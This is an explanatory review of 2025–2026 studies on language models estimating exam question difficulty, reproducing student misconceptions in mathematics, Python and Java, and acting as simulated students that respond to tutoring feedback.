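*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could label 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 recognised easy questions fairly well but did extremely poorly on hard ones, and GPT-4.1 outperformed all three. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model, did better still after training on about 1,000 questions of known difficulty. Its weighted kappa (which penalises large errors more than small ones) was 0.625, compared with 0.578 for GPT-4.1 at its best settings.

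Newer models seem to do better on medical questions. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, October 2026) tested 12 models on 201 of the USMLE questions and 158 questions from the certifying exam for American physician assistants. Claude Opus 5's difficulty estimates had rank correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 with the real difficulties, and GPT-5.6 Sol's had 0.39 and 0.42. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 0.36 on the full set of USMLE questions. With only 201 questions, the margin of error is about 0.1 either way, so the improvement over GPT-5 is likely but not certain. A system trained to predict difficulty won a 2024 competition on the same 201 questions with a score of 0.25.

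The newer models still underestimated difficulty. They gave their ratings as percentiles, which should average about 50. Opus 5's ratings averaged 25 on the USMLE questions and 20 on the others, and GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 19 and 12.

Xiong and colleagues tried to correct this by having Opus 5 write a guide to difficulty. They showed it several hundred other questions with their real difficulties and had it describe what distinguished the hard ones from the easy ones. One of its examples of a harder question asks which condition in a patient's history rules out a copper contraceptive coil. The answer is Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism, and a candidate who has never learned the connection will struggle to work it out from the case. In another guide, for comparing pairs of questions, Opus 5 warned against assuming that a fact is easy for people because it seems elementary to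 a language model.

Learning from the guide what real candidates found hard made the models less optimistic but no better at telling hard questions from easy ones. Opus 5's average difficulty rating for the USMLE questions rose from 25 to 39, and its weighted kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.33. But its rank correlation stayed at 0.44, and the other four commercial models ranked the questions slightly worse than before.

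Comparing questions works better than rating them one at a time. In a companion study, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, showed six open models two questions at a time and asked which was harder. They then combined the answers using the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A judged harder than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(difficulty of A − difficulty of B)))

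This is the Rasch formula with a second question in place of the student. It lets software place hundreds of questions on one scale without comparing every pair. The comparisons predicted real difficulty better than the same models' ratings did. A system that combined the comparisons with other information about the questions, including how the models answered them, reached 0.45 and 0.49 on the two exams, about the same as Opus 5 on its own. Most of that performance came from the comparisons, and the models' answers added little.

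Models may have particular trouble judging questions they have written themselves. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026), a model wrote questions for data science courses and labelled their difficulty. The labels had a correlation of only 0.06 with how students did on 311 of the questions. Each question had only about 25 student answers, which would weaken a real correlation but is unlikely to remove it. The labels depended partly on the question's format and on the kind of thinking the model meant it to test.

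### Questions that look easy

A correlation over a whole exam can hide a group of questions that a model consistently misjudges. La Hadi, Alibasa and colleagues (2026), in *The “Easy Trap”*, found such a group in basic arithmetic. In their study, 770 Indonesian undergraduates answered 32 multiple-choice questions without calculators, and four AI systems rated the questions' difficulty on a scale from 1 to 100, five times each. The ratings' rank correlations with the Rasch-style difficulties were 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.62 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.57 for ChatGPT 5.2 and 0.52 for Microsoft Copilot. With so few questions, these differences don't show which system is best.

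The questions whose difficulty the systems underestimated most were all about fractions. Only 34% of the students correctly answered 100 ÷ ½, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. The systems rated its difficulty at 12 out of 100 on average. Many students chose 50, the result of dividing by 2. La Hadi and colleagues attribute this to a belief that division always makes a number smaller. Another question asked for an estimate of 12/13 + 7/8. Both fractions are close to 1, so the answer is about 2, but only 38% of the students chose it. Popular wrong answers were 19 and 21, the sums of the numerators and of the denominators. The systems gave this question an average difficulty of 13.

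La Hadi and colleagues suggest that the systems judge a question by how early schools teach the topic and how few steps it takes. By those standards, 100 ÷ ½ is very easy. A misconception can make such a question hard without adding steps, because a student who has it can quickly reach the wrong answer and not notice the mistake. The order of topics in textbooks may have misled high-school teachers in Nathan and Koedinger's study in a similar way.

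The experiment did not test this explanation directly, and the researchers picked the five worst cases after seeing the results. But the errors on fractions were mostly in the same direction, so they are unlikely to be random. If the explanation is right, difficulty ratings are least reliable for questions that reveal misconceptions, which are often the ones a teacher most needs to know about.

### What researchers can extract from a model

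A model may contain information about difficulty that it doesn't use when someone asks for a rating. Researchers look for such information with probes. As a model reads a question, it computes thousands of internal values, h₁, h₂ and so on. A linear probe predicts difficulty as a weighted sum of these values:

predicted difficulty = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Researchers fit the probe's weights to the known difficulties of some questions, then test the probe on others. They can take the values before the model starts writing its answer.

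Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 open models. For competition mathematics problems, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with a difficulty score based on human results, and even the weakest models gave 0.82. The best result for programming problems was 0.81. Larger models gave only slightly better results. According to the curve they fitted to the mathematics results, a model ten times larger would close only about 10% of the remaining gap to a perfect correlation.

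These figures are far higher than those for ratings, but much of the difference may not come from hidden knowledge. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) repeated the mathematics experiment with a simple statistical model based only on which words appeared in each problem. It reached 0.72 to 0.74, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the probes. The vocabulary of a competition problem evidently indicates a lot about its difficulty, perhaps because it reveals the topic. The probes did detect something beyond vocabulary, but this added only about 0.1.

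Probes also have an advantage over asking a model directly, because they are trained on hundreds of questions of known difficulty. Li and colleagues gave their models no such examples. The two approaches have also mostly been applied to different exams, and medical questions may be unusually hard to rank by difficulty. The people who write medical questions follow rules against padding, misleading details and overcomplicated wording, which removes clues that a statistical method could use.

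*Structured but Silent* (2026) compares probing and prompting more directly, although it concerns the capabilities a task requires, not how hard people find it. Probes of Llama 3.1 8B classified tasks correctly on all three of the study's scales in 94% of cases, compared with 68% for the model when prompted with four examples. This is good evidence that a model can contain information that its answers leave out, but the probes again had more examples to learn from.

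Models can also fail to describe how they solved a question. In *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025), eight models often answered reading questions correctly but could not identify features of their own reasoning, such as which sentences they had used as evidence. This weakness would make it hard for a model to estimate difficulty by counting the steps a reader has to take.

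The probes also show that a model can become a stronger solver without losing information about which problems people find hard. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained some probes to predict human difficulty and others to predict how often the model itself would succeed on the same problems. When they let GPT-OSS-20B reason for longer, it solved more problems, and its own success became harder to predict, with the correlation falling from 0.58 to 0.40. The correlation for human difficulty hardly changed, going from 0.84 to 0.83.

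Some of that information shows in how the model reasons. GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. *Cognitive Episodes in LLM Reasoning Traces Enable Interpretable Human Item Difficulty Prediction* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this by dividing models' written reasoning into episodes, each with a different function in solving the problem. The method predicts human difficulty from the text of the question, the length of the reasoning, how the model divides its effort among the episodes and how it moves between them. On the SAT questions, its average score was 8.1% higher in relative terms than that of language models trained directly to predict difficulty, equivalent to going from 0.60 to about 0.65. On harder questions, the reasoning was longer and also went back and forth more.

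Asking a model about something other than difficulty can also give better information. Xiong and colleagues describe a study in which Razavi and Powers (2026) had a language model rate primary-school questions on features chosen by experts, 20 for mathematics and 13 for reading. A separate statistical model then learned to predict difficulty from the ratings. Across 5,170 questions, its predictions correlated with real difficulty at up to 0.87. The questions ranged from kindergarten to fifth grade, which may have made them easier to rank.

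Probes, reasoning features and expert-chosen features all rely on difficulties measured from real people to decide how much weight each clue deserves. An exam board with a large stock of old questions can use them to judge new ones. Somebody writing the first questions on a new subject has no such data and has to rely on direct ratings or comparisons, or on a simulated class. In the simulations by Acquaye and colleagues, models that were weaker at mathematics predicted real difficulty better than stronger ones, which is what the Rasch example would suggest. (Researchers have also tried to weaken strong models deliberately, by limiting their memory or training them on students' errors.)

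### Which wrong answer people choose

Two questions can be equally difficult for different reasons. If 40% of people fail each question, nearly all of those who fail the first may choose the same wrong option, while the errors on the second are spread evenly across the wrong options. The Rasch model treats the two questions alike because it only uses whether each answer was right.

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, examined whether models favor the same wrong options as students. They used 3,202 four-option questions in subjects from biology to the humanities, each answered by at least 50 students. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and weren't told to imitate anyone.

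A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so researchers can measure the probability of each wrong option even when the model chooses the right one. Liu and colleagues did this in two ways. When they showed a model all four options and measured the probabilities of the letters A to D, the probabilities of the wrong options correlated at 0.28 to 0.37 with the shares of students who chose them. When they showed only the question and measured the probability of each option's full text, the correlations were 0.13 to 0.18. The first method may have worked better because students also see all the options together. Even a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in students' choices.

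When the models saw the options and answered wrongly, they chose the students' most popular wrong option 49 to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The smallest Qwen model did so in 52% of its errors and the largest in 59%.

Liu and colleagues also gave each error an alignment score, the share of students who chose the model's wrong option divided by the share who chose the most popular wrong option. Suppose the wrong options are B, C and D, chosen by 30%, 20% and 15% of students. A model that chooses C scores 20/30, or 0.67. The models averaged 0.73 to 0.80. Choosing at random among the three wrong options in this example would average 0.72, so these scores are harder to interpret than the percentages of matching errors.

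The match between models' and students' errors becomes less useful as models improve. The largest Qwen model got only 435 of the 3,202 questions wrong, so the 59% figure applies to about one question in seven. Those questions may be unusual, for example because their wording misleads both people and models. The model got the other questions right, so its answers to them don't show which wrong option students prefer, and a stronger model would make even fewer errors. Researchers can still use the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options on every question, if its developer lets them see those probabilities.

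## Reproducing a misconception the model has been told about

Strong models make few mistakes of their own, so researchers who want a model to err like a student usually have to ask it to. They describe a misconception to the model and ask how someone who holds it would answer a particular question.

Suppose a model is told that a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger. To predict her answer to 182 − 125, the model must find the step where her belief makes a difference, which is the units column. It must do that step her way (5 − 2 = 3) and the rest correctly, which gives 63. It can fail by misapplying her rule, by adding a mistake she wouldn't make, or by solving the problem correctly and answering 57.

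### Thirty misconceptions about Python

Yeltekin and Bauer tested 13 models on this task in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (October 2026). They took 30 misconceptions about Python from ProgMiscon, an online catalogue of beginners' mistaken beliefs. Claude Fable 5 wrote two questions for each misconception, one with four options and one true-or-false. The researchers checked all 60 questions and revised four. Every question has a wrong answer that follows from the misconception.

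One question tests the belief that Python always evaluates both sides of an "and". The program creates an empty list called lst and checks this condition:

`len(lst) > 0 and lst[0] == 1`

If the condition is true, the program prints "first element is 1", and otherwise it prints "safe". The list is empty, so the left side is false. An "and" with a false left side can't be true, so Python skips the right side and prints "safe". A student who thinks Python evaluates both sides would expect it to look up lst[0], the first element of a list that has none, and stop with an IndexError. The model should therefore choose the IndexError. (In 2020 somebody reported this skipping as a bug on Python's issue tracker. steven.daprano (2020) replied that it was intentional and allowed programmers to write exactly this kind of check.)

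The imaginary student in this question knows a lot about Python. A real beginner with the same misconception might not know that looking up the first element of an empty list causes an error. She might assume that the lookup gives an empty result, reason that an empty result is not equal to 1, and choose the correct answer, "safe".

The table shows results for seven of the models.

| | Solved the question | Gave the misconception's answer when asked to | Gave the correct answer instead | Diagnosed the misconception in own words | Picked it from a list of 30 |
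|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 96.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 3.3% | 91.7% | 98.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0% | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 86.7% | 11.6% | 76.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-coder 30B | 96.7% | 45.0% | 53.3% | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 7B | 83.3% | 53.4% | 33.3% | 65.0% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3% | 38.3% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 53.3% |

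The second column is an easier test than it looks, because a true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, and a model can solve it and give the opposite without considering the misconception. A model that did this and picked at random among the three wrong options of each four-option question would score about 67% overall. Opus 5 clearly did more than this, since it failed on only two questions and so must have given the misconception's answer to at least 28 of the 30 four-option questions. The wording of the options may have helped. In the example, the IndexError option mentions evaluating lst[0], which is close to a statement of the misconception.

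Qwen3-coder 30B could solve nearly all the questions but had trouble answering them incorrectly when told to follow a misconception. Yeltekin and Bauer read its reasoning and found that it started by assuming the misconception, then switched midway to solving the problem. They attribute this to its training on large amounts of correct code. Their explanation is supported by the results for Qwen3 30B, a general model of the same size, which was much better at following the misconception. But among the smallest models, the coding version of Qwen2.5 followed the misconception more often than the general version, so training on code can't be the whole explanation.

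To test diagnosis, the researchers reversed the task, giving each model a question with the misconception's answer and asking what the student believed. Opus 5 described the right misconception for 96.7% of the true-or-false questions but only 76.7% of the four-option ones. A wrong answer to a four-option question can have several causes. For example, a student who misread > as ≥ would also expect an IndexError in the program above, because 0 ≥ 0 is true and Python would go on to evaluate the right side. When Opus 5 was given a list of 30 candidate misconceptions, which rules out most such alternatives, it reached 96.7% on both kinds of question.

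No students answered these questions, so the answer matched to each misconception is the one that should follow from its description. The study can't show whether students with the misconception choose that answer, or how common the misconception is. Claude Fable 5 helped to judge the written diagnoses, with human review. This could have favoured other Claude models, but GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well.

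### GPT-4 on school mathematics

Three years earlier, the same task was much harder for the best models. *Novice Learner and Expert Tutor* (Liu, Sonkar and colleagues, 2023) used 213 mathematics questions from Eedi, a teaching platform whose experts had linked many of the wrong options to particular misconceptions. GPT-4 solved 94.8% of the questions when it had to explain its reasoning. Given a description of a misconception and asked for the matching option, it succeeded 61.7% of the time, even though the prompt included a warning in capital letters not to just give the correct answer. When it didn't have to explain its reasoning, it succeeded 53.4% of the time.

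GPT-4 could also diagnose a misconception from a wrong answer when it had only a few candidates to choose from. It picked the right misconception 91.9% of the time from a list of four, but only 39.8% of the time from a list of 100.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 98.3% with a list of 30 suggests a lot of progress since then. But part of the difference may come from the questions. Claude Fable 5 wrote each Python question to fit one description, while the Eedi options come from real tests, and several of the 319 misconceptions behind them may explain the same answer.

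### When the description allows several answers

Answer options make the task easier, because a model that has misunderstood the misconception may see that its answer isn't listed and try again. Chen and colleagues offered no options in their test of mathematical misconceptions, so the models had to write the exact answer that each faulty rule produces. One of the rules is that √(a² + b²) equals a + b. A student who follows it evaluates √(x² + 4) at x = 3 as 3 + 2, and gets 5 instead of about 3.61.

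The nine open models in this test gave the expected wrong answer 32.3% of the time on average when they had a description of the misconception. The best of them, Qwen3-80B-Think, managed 53.9%. A worked example was more useful than a description. After seeing one of a student's mistakes with all the steps, the models predicted the same student's answer to a differently worded problem 46.5% of the time. (The size of this advantage is uncertain, because the problems in the two tests were not the same and 24 of the misconceptions appeared only in the test with descriptions.)

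Chen and colleagues give two explanations for the low scores. The first is that training models to be helpful encourages them to correct a misconception instead of acting on it. The second is that descriptions of misconceptions use words such as "distribute" and "cancel" without specifying where the student does this, whereas a worked example shows where.

In *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of vague error descriptions. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 answer 429 Eedi questions, each time as a student making a specified error, and checked the answers by hand. The answer was consistent with a reasonable reading of the error description in 92% of cases, but it matched an option that Eedi's experts had written for that error in only 62%.

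One of their examples asks for a simplification of (6 + 9m)/3, which is 2 + 3m. The named error is forgetting to divide both terms by 3. A student who divides only the 6 gets 2 + 9m, and one who divides only the 9m gets 6 + 3m. Both answers fit this description, so a test that accepts only one will mark the other as a failure. This may have lowered the scores in the test by Chen and colleagues, which accepted only one answer per problem.

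### Supplying the errors as well

Somebody writing a multiple-choice test has to think of the errors before working out the wrong answers they produce. In their main experiment, Zengaffinen and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 only the question and asked for three wrong options. With reasoning, each model reproduced 52% of the wrong options that experts had written. When the models had to answer immediately, DeepSeek-V3.2 reproduced 34% and GLM-4.7 42%.

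In their written reasoning, the models solved the problem correctly in over 90% of cases before suggesting any wrong answers, and then usually returned to a particular step and introduced an error there. On 15 problems that the researchers read closely, DeepSeek-V3.2 considered an average of 12.6 possible student solutions before settling on three answers.

Being good at mathematics helps with this method, because a model that constructs errors deliberately has to know which step it is getting wrong. The smaller gpt-oss-20b reproduced only 30% of the experts' options, and giving DeepSeek-V3.2 the correct answer raised its score from 52% to 56%. In the simulated classes of Acquaye and colleagues, however, weaker models did better.

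Zengaffinen and colleagues conclude that the models are good at carrying out errors, and that most of their failures occur in solving the problem or choosing among the candidate answers. The evidence about choosing is weak. On 30 problems with poor results, the models rejected about one answer per problem that followed from a plausible error, but a model that can choose only three of a dozen candidates has to reject some plausible ones.

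Wrong options that match the experts' may also differ from the errors students make. Feng, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via Large Language Models*, had already found that models could write mathematically valid wrong options but did not fully anticipate students' common errors.

Worden and colleagues had records of which options pupils chose. They asked four open models to name the most common wrong option and the least common one for each question. Guessing would find the least common one 35.8% of the time, and three of the models did worse than that. The worst, the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-Next-80B, got only 20.5%. Some of the 236 questions had as few as ten responses, so one or two pupils could decide which option counted as most or least common. But such noise would pull scores towards chance, so it wouldn't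 explain a score that far below it. Worden and colleagues suggest that the models recognise well-known errors but can't identify the ones pupils find implausible.

Data on students' choices can help here. In *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2025) trained a model to judge which of two wrong options students would find more plausible. This was a step towards training another model to write more tempting wrong options.

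### Simulated errors in Java programs

A wrong program can take many more forms than a wrong number. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, asked five models for faulty solutions to 37 introductory Java problems. Each solution had to compile and contain exactly one logical error that a student could plausibly make. The researchers compared these solutions with about 74,000 different faulty programs by students at Virginia Tech.

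Each generated program was scored by the number of changes needed to turn its structure into that of the most similar student program. With the best prompts, programs from Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok Code Fast 1 needed about 16 changes on average, while GPT-5's needed at least 80. It's hard to tell whether 16 is close without knowing how much students' programs usually differ from one another. Because each program is compared only with its closest match, a model could also score well by repeating an error that a single student made.

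Two of the researchers then judged 401 programs, 205 written by students and 196 by Claude Sonnet 4, without knowing which were which. They attributed 164 of Claude's programs (83.7%) to students. Keramati and colleagues conclude that the model's errors are functionally indistinguishable from real ones, but they don't report how often the raters correctly identified the students' programs. Raters who couldn't tell the two sources apart could produce the same 83.7% by attributing most programs to students.

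In the same comparison, the raters found Claude's errors more plausible than the students' real ones, with averages of 4.27 and 3.78 on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude's programs mostly had neat, textbook mistakes, while the students' programs were messier.

| Type of error | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition in an "if" or a loop | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Off by one, or wrong at the edge cases | 12.2% | 21.9% |
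| Misunderstood the problem or method | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Fits no named category | 28.3% | 7.1% |

The last row includes programs with several faults and programs whose whole approach was wrong. The instruction to make exactly one error must explain some of this difference. Even so, a teacher who prepared for class by studying Claude's programs would expect simpler mistakes than the students will make.

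Keramati and colleagues treat a larger number of student submissions as a sign that a problem is harder. On harder problems, the models' errors were more varied but less like the students'. Program length might explain both findings. If harder problems need longer programs, any two programs will tend to differ in more places. But harder problems also had more student programs to compare with, which should have made a close match easier to find.

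### From a named error to a person's answer

A prediction of what somebody will write depends on which misconceptions they might have and on what each would lead them to write:

P(answer) = Σ P(misconception) × P(answer | misconception)

The sum covers every misconception the person might have and the possibility that they have none. A test that names the error measures only how well a model estimates the last term. A model could apply every error perfectly and still fail to identify which one a pupil has. Even the most common bug in VanLehn's data accounted for only 27% of the tests with bugs.

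The two abilities don't seem to be correlated in practice. The studies by Chen and colleagues and by Worden and colleagues included the same four open models.

| | Applied a described misconception | Named pupils' most common wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 53.9% | 40.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.8% | 35.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.6% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 30.6% | 47.9% |

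The models that were best at applying a misconception were the worst at predicting the popular wrong answer. Four models are too few to show that one ability harms the other, but a model could plausibly be good at one and bad at the other. Anyone who has read enough teaching materials may know that 2/5 is a common wrong answer to 1/2 + 1/3 without working through the faulty rule that produces it. Worden and colleagues suspect that long reasoning interferes with this kind of recognition.

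Predicting an individual's error was harder still. Even after reading a pupil's earlier work, the four models predicted the exact wrong answer only 3.7 to 13.5% of the time. Many of these problems had no answer options, so this is better than guessing, and stronger models may do better. But Yeltekin and Bauer's prompts told the models what the student believed, and a tutor usually has to find that out. (One alternative, in *StudentSim* (2026), is to train a separate simulator on each learner's records.)

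The ability to apply a named error is still useful when there is good evidence of what a person believes. It can also help gather that evidence. If a tutor suspects that a student has one of two misconceptions, a model can apply each to a list of possible questions and pick out those where they lead to different answers.

To reproduce the errors of a whole class, a model also needs information about how common each error is. Keramati and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of programming errors by GPT-4 and by students. By default, GPT-4 did not make different kinds of error in realistic proportions, but it could when the prompt described the common errors and how often students made them.

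## Thinking and responding like a novice during tutoring

A pupil who answers 63 to 182 − 125, because she took 2 from 5 in the ones column, may see her mistake if the teacher explains that she can't swap the digits in a column. She probably won't see it if the teacher reminds her to reduce the tens digit after borrowing, because she didn't borrow. A simulated student with the same misconception should react differently to the two comments.

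Do and colleagues tested whether models do this by giving them three kinds of feedback on the same wrong answer:

- targeted feedback, which addresses the misconception behind the answer;
- misaligned feedback, which addresses a different misconception about the same topic;
- generic feedback, which was always "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"

They counted how often the simulated student then switched to the correct answer, which they call a flip. The Selective Flip Score (SFS) compares the flip rates after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback (F_T, F_M and F_G):

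SFS = F_T − (F_M + F_G) / 2

On problems from MalruleLib, Chen and colleagues' collection of misconceptions, Llama 3.3 70B flipped 91% of the time after targeted feedback, 89% after misaligned feedback and 73% after generic feedback. Its score was 0.91 − (0.89 + 0.73)/2 = 0.10. A hypothetical student who flipped 80%, 20% and 10% of the time for the same three types of feedback would score 0.80 − (0.20 + 0.10)/2 = 0.65.

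The table gives the results for all seven models in the study. They are open-weight models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, and stronger models have since replaced them. The last column comes from questions on the teaching platform Eedi.

| | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS | SFS on Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
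| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 80B Instruct | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Even the Llama models were less selective than their scores suggest. The formula can be rewritten as

SFS = (F_T − F_M) + (F_M − F_G) / 2

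The first part measures the effect of the feedback being relevant, and the second measures the effect of it explaining anything at all. For Llama 3.3 70B, the first is 0.02 and the second is 0.08. The model was more likely to correct itself when the teacher offered an explanation, but what the explanation was about made almost no difference.

### Solving the problem again

In one problem, a student has to solve |x + 1| = −14 and answers 13. The equation has no solution, because an absolute value is never negative. When the teacher pointed out that absolute values can't be negative, Qwen3 80B Thinking, playing the student, accepted the point and corrected itself. In another run, the teacher warned against separating the x from the 1 inside the bars. The model replied that it had forgotten that absolute values can't be negative, which the teacher had not mentioned.

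Do and colleagues conclude that any correction prompts the models to drop the student's belief and solve the problem with their own knowledge. The results for generic feedback support this, since five of the seven models got the right answer over 90% of the time when told only that their answer was wrong. Do and colleagues call this sycophantic, although the models rarely just agreed with the teacher and usually gave a reasoned correction that referred to the feedback.

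In another version of the experiment, the model explained its wrong answer before it heard from the teacher, but this did not help. The stronger models gave coherent explanations that fitted the misconception, then abandoned them after any kind of feedback.

Do and colleagues also report that models that are better at solving the problems are less selective. But they measured problem-solving ability by the flip rate after generic feedback, and they subtract that same rate to calculate the selectivity score. A model with a high flip rate will therefore tend to have a low score, so this correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

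The results for misaligned feedback are also hard to interpret. The prompt included the wrong answer the model had given and a statement that the model believed it, but not the misconception behind it. Different faulty rules can lead to the same answer, such as 67 for 80 − 27. Unless the prompt specifies the rule, the model may be unable to distinguish feedback about its own mistake from feedback about someone else's. This problem doesn't affect the results for generic feedback, which describes no mistake.

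Xu and colleagues told the models what the student believed. Their simulated third-grader always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, and his profile says he doesn't learn to borrow even if the teacher tries to teach him. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325, he should have said 315, but the model gave the correct answer, 295. In 67% of the departures from his profile, the student showed too much skill, as in this example. In another 12%, he noticed a mistake or learned something when he shouldn't have.

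When the misconception was spelled out, more capable models generally kept to the student profile better, the opposite of the trend Do and colleagues found. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5.3-chat, because the test cases were its own earlier failures. More reasoning didn't reliably help. During conversations, GPT-5.5 broke the profile more often with high reasoning effort than with none. A strong model may follow a description of a student well, but long reasoning also gives it more opportunity to solve the problem.

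### Training a model to be selective

Do and colleagues then trained two small models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, to respond selectively. They started with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples, in which a student corrects their answer after targeted feedback but argues, hesitates or sticks to the answer after the other two kinds. This training raised Qwen's score by 0.56 on MalruleLib and 0.25 on Eedi, and Llama's by 0.45 and 0.09. The gains were smaller on Eedi, where more finely divided misconceptions may make it harder to tell relevant feedback from irrelevant feedback.

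The next step was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out several replies and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The rewards were:

| | Switches to the correct answer | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| After targeted feedback | +1 | −1 |
| After misaligned or generic feedback | −0.5 | +0.5 |

After targeted feedback, the average reward is F_T − (1 − F_T), or 2F_T − 1. After misaligned feedback, it is −0.5F_M + 0.5(1 − F_M), or 0.5 − F_M, and after generic feedback it is 0.5 − F_G. If the three kinds of feedback are equally common, the overall average is

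(2F_T − F_M − F_G) / 3 = (2/3) × SFS

Increasing the reward therefore increases the Selective Flip Score. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, this step made the model more responsive to targeted feedback without making it more responsive to misaligned feedback. In the fourth, Llama on Eedi, the model became more responsive to both kinds of feedback. Models trained on one dataset also improved considerably on the other, so their learning was not limited to particular problems.

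Another approach separates what the student knows from what the student says. The simulator in *AdaTutor* (2026) keeps a record of what the student knows and updates it after each piece of feedback, before writing the student's reply.

### Are real students this selective?

To get a perfect Selective Flip Score, a student would have to correct the answer every time after targeted feedback and never otherwise. Do and colleagues did not measure whether real students come close to this. They gave no feedback to students, and their training examples came from a model instructed to be selective.

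There are good reasons to doubt that students are so selective. A pupil who made a slip may only need to be told to try again. On a question with four options, a pupil who is told her answer is wrong has a one in three chance of guessing the right one. VanLehn found that even systematic errors can disappear in the middle of a test. Sleeman and colleagues found that teaching the correct method again can also work without addressing the particular error. But a pupil may not understand two sentences of feedback even when they describe exactly what she did wrong.

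Suppose real pupils flipped 50% of the time after targeted feedback, 30% after misaligned feedback and 25% after generic feedback. Their score would be about 0.23. A simulator that matched these rates would get the same score, while one trained to reach 0.65 would look better but behave less like the pupils. A better test would measure the three rates in real pupils and check how closely a simulator matches each one.

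Other researchers have used quite different standards. *StudentSim* measures how often a simulated student answers correctly after a tutor's guidance, and a higher score is always better. In chess, where the correct answer is the move a chess engine recommends, GPT-5.4 scored 0.72 and the simulators trained for the study averaged 0.91. A simulator that gave in to every correction would do very well on this measure but score 0 on the Selective Flip Score. The third-grader in the experiment by Xu and colleagues is not supposed to learn at all, because teachers use the exercise to practise finding out how he thinks. A simulator that never gave in would also score 0 on the Selective Flip Score.

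None of these standards comes from observing how students react to feedback, though they may suit their purposes. A teacher who practises on a simulated student, or a developer who trains an AI tutor on one, could learn to expect students who are much easier or harder to persuade than real ones.

### Thinking aloud

Psychologists study problem solving by asking people to say what they are thinking as they work. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used 630 remarks that 10 university students made while working on chemistry problems with tutoring software. They asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. The prompt contained only the previous remark in one condition, and added the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback in the other.

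The students' remarks were short and often incomplete. After one student said "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 wrote that it would lay the problem out step by step, then reconstructed and solved the whole problem. After another said "Let's get the second hint", the model explained how to calculate the amount of glucose from the amount of hydrogen.

Borchers and colleagues compared the remarks using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Similarity on this measure is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. GPT-4.1's remarks had an average similarity of 0.16 to what the students said next, or 0.19 with the additional context. They also resembled the context much more than the students' own remarks did, and this gap grew from 0.22 to 0.44 when the model had more context. Borchers and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning is too coherent for a novice. Some of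 this gap may be due to length, because a long remark that restates the problem will resemble the context. The prompt also included little about how novices talk, so a more detailed one might have produced more realistic remarks.

GPT-4.1 also predicted whether each student would get the next step right.

| | Previous remark only | With more context |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of success | 69% | 83% |
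| Actual success rate | 36% | 36% |
| Overestimate | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| AUROC | 0.53 | 0.57 |

More context increased the overestimate. It may also have made the model slightly better at predicting which steps would go wrong, but the difference in AUROC is small enough to be due to chance. Seeing the answers to trivia questions had a similar effect on Tullis and Feder's students.

Much of the overestimate seems to depend on how the researchers asked. When GPT-4.1 had to answer yes or no instead of giving a probability, it predicted success on 42% of the steps with little context and 56% with more, only 6 and 20 percentage points too high. Its answers were still nearly useless for telling which steps would go wrong.

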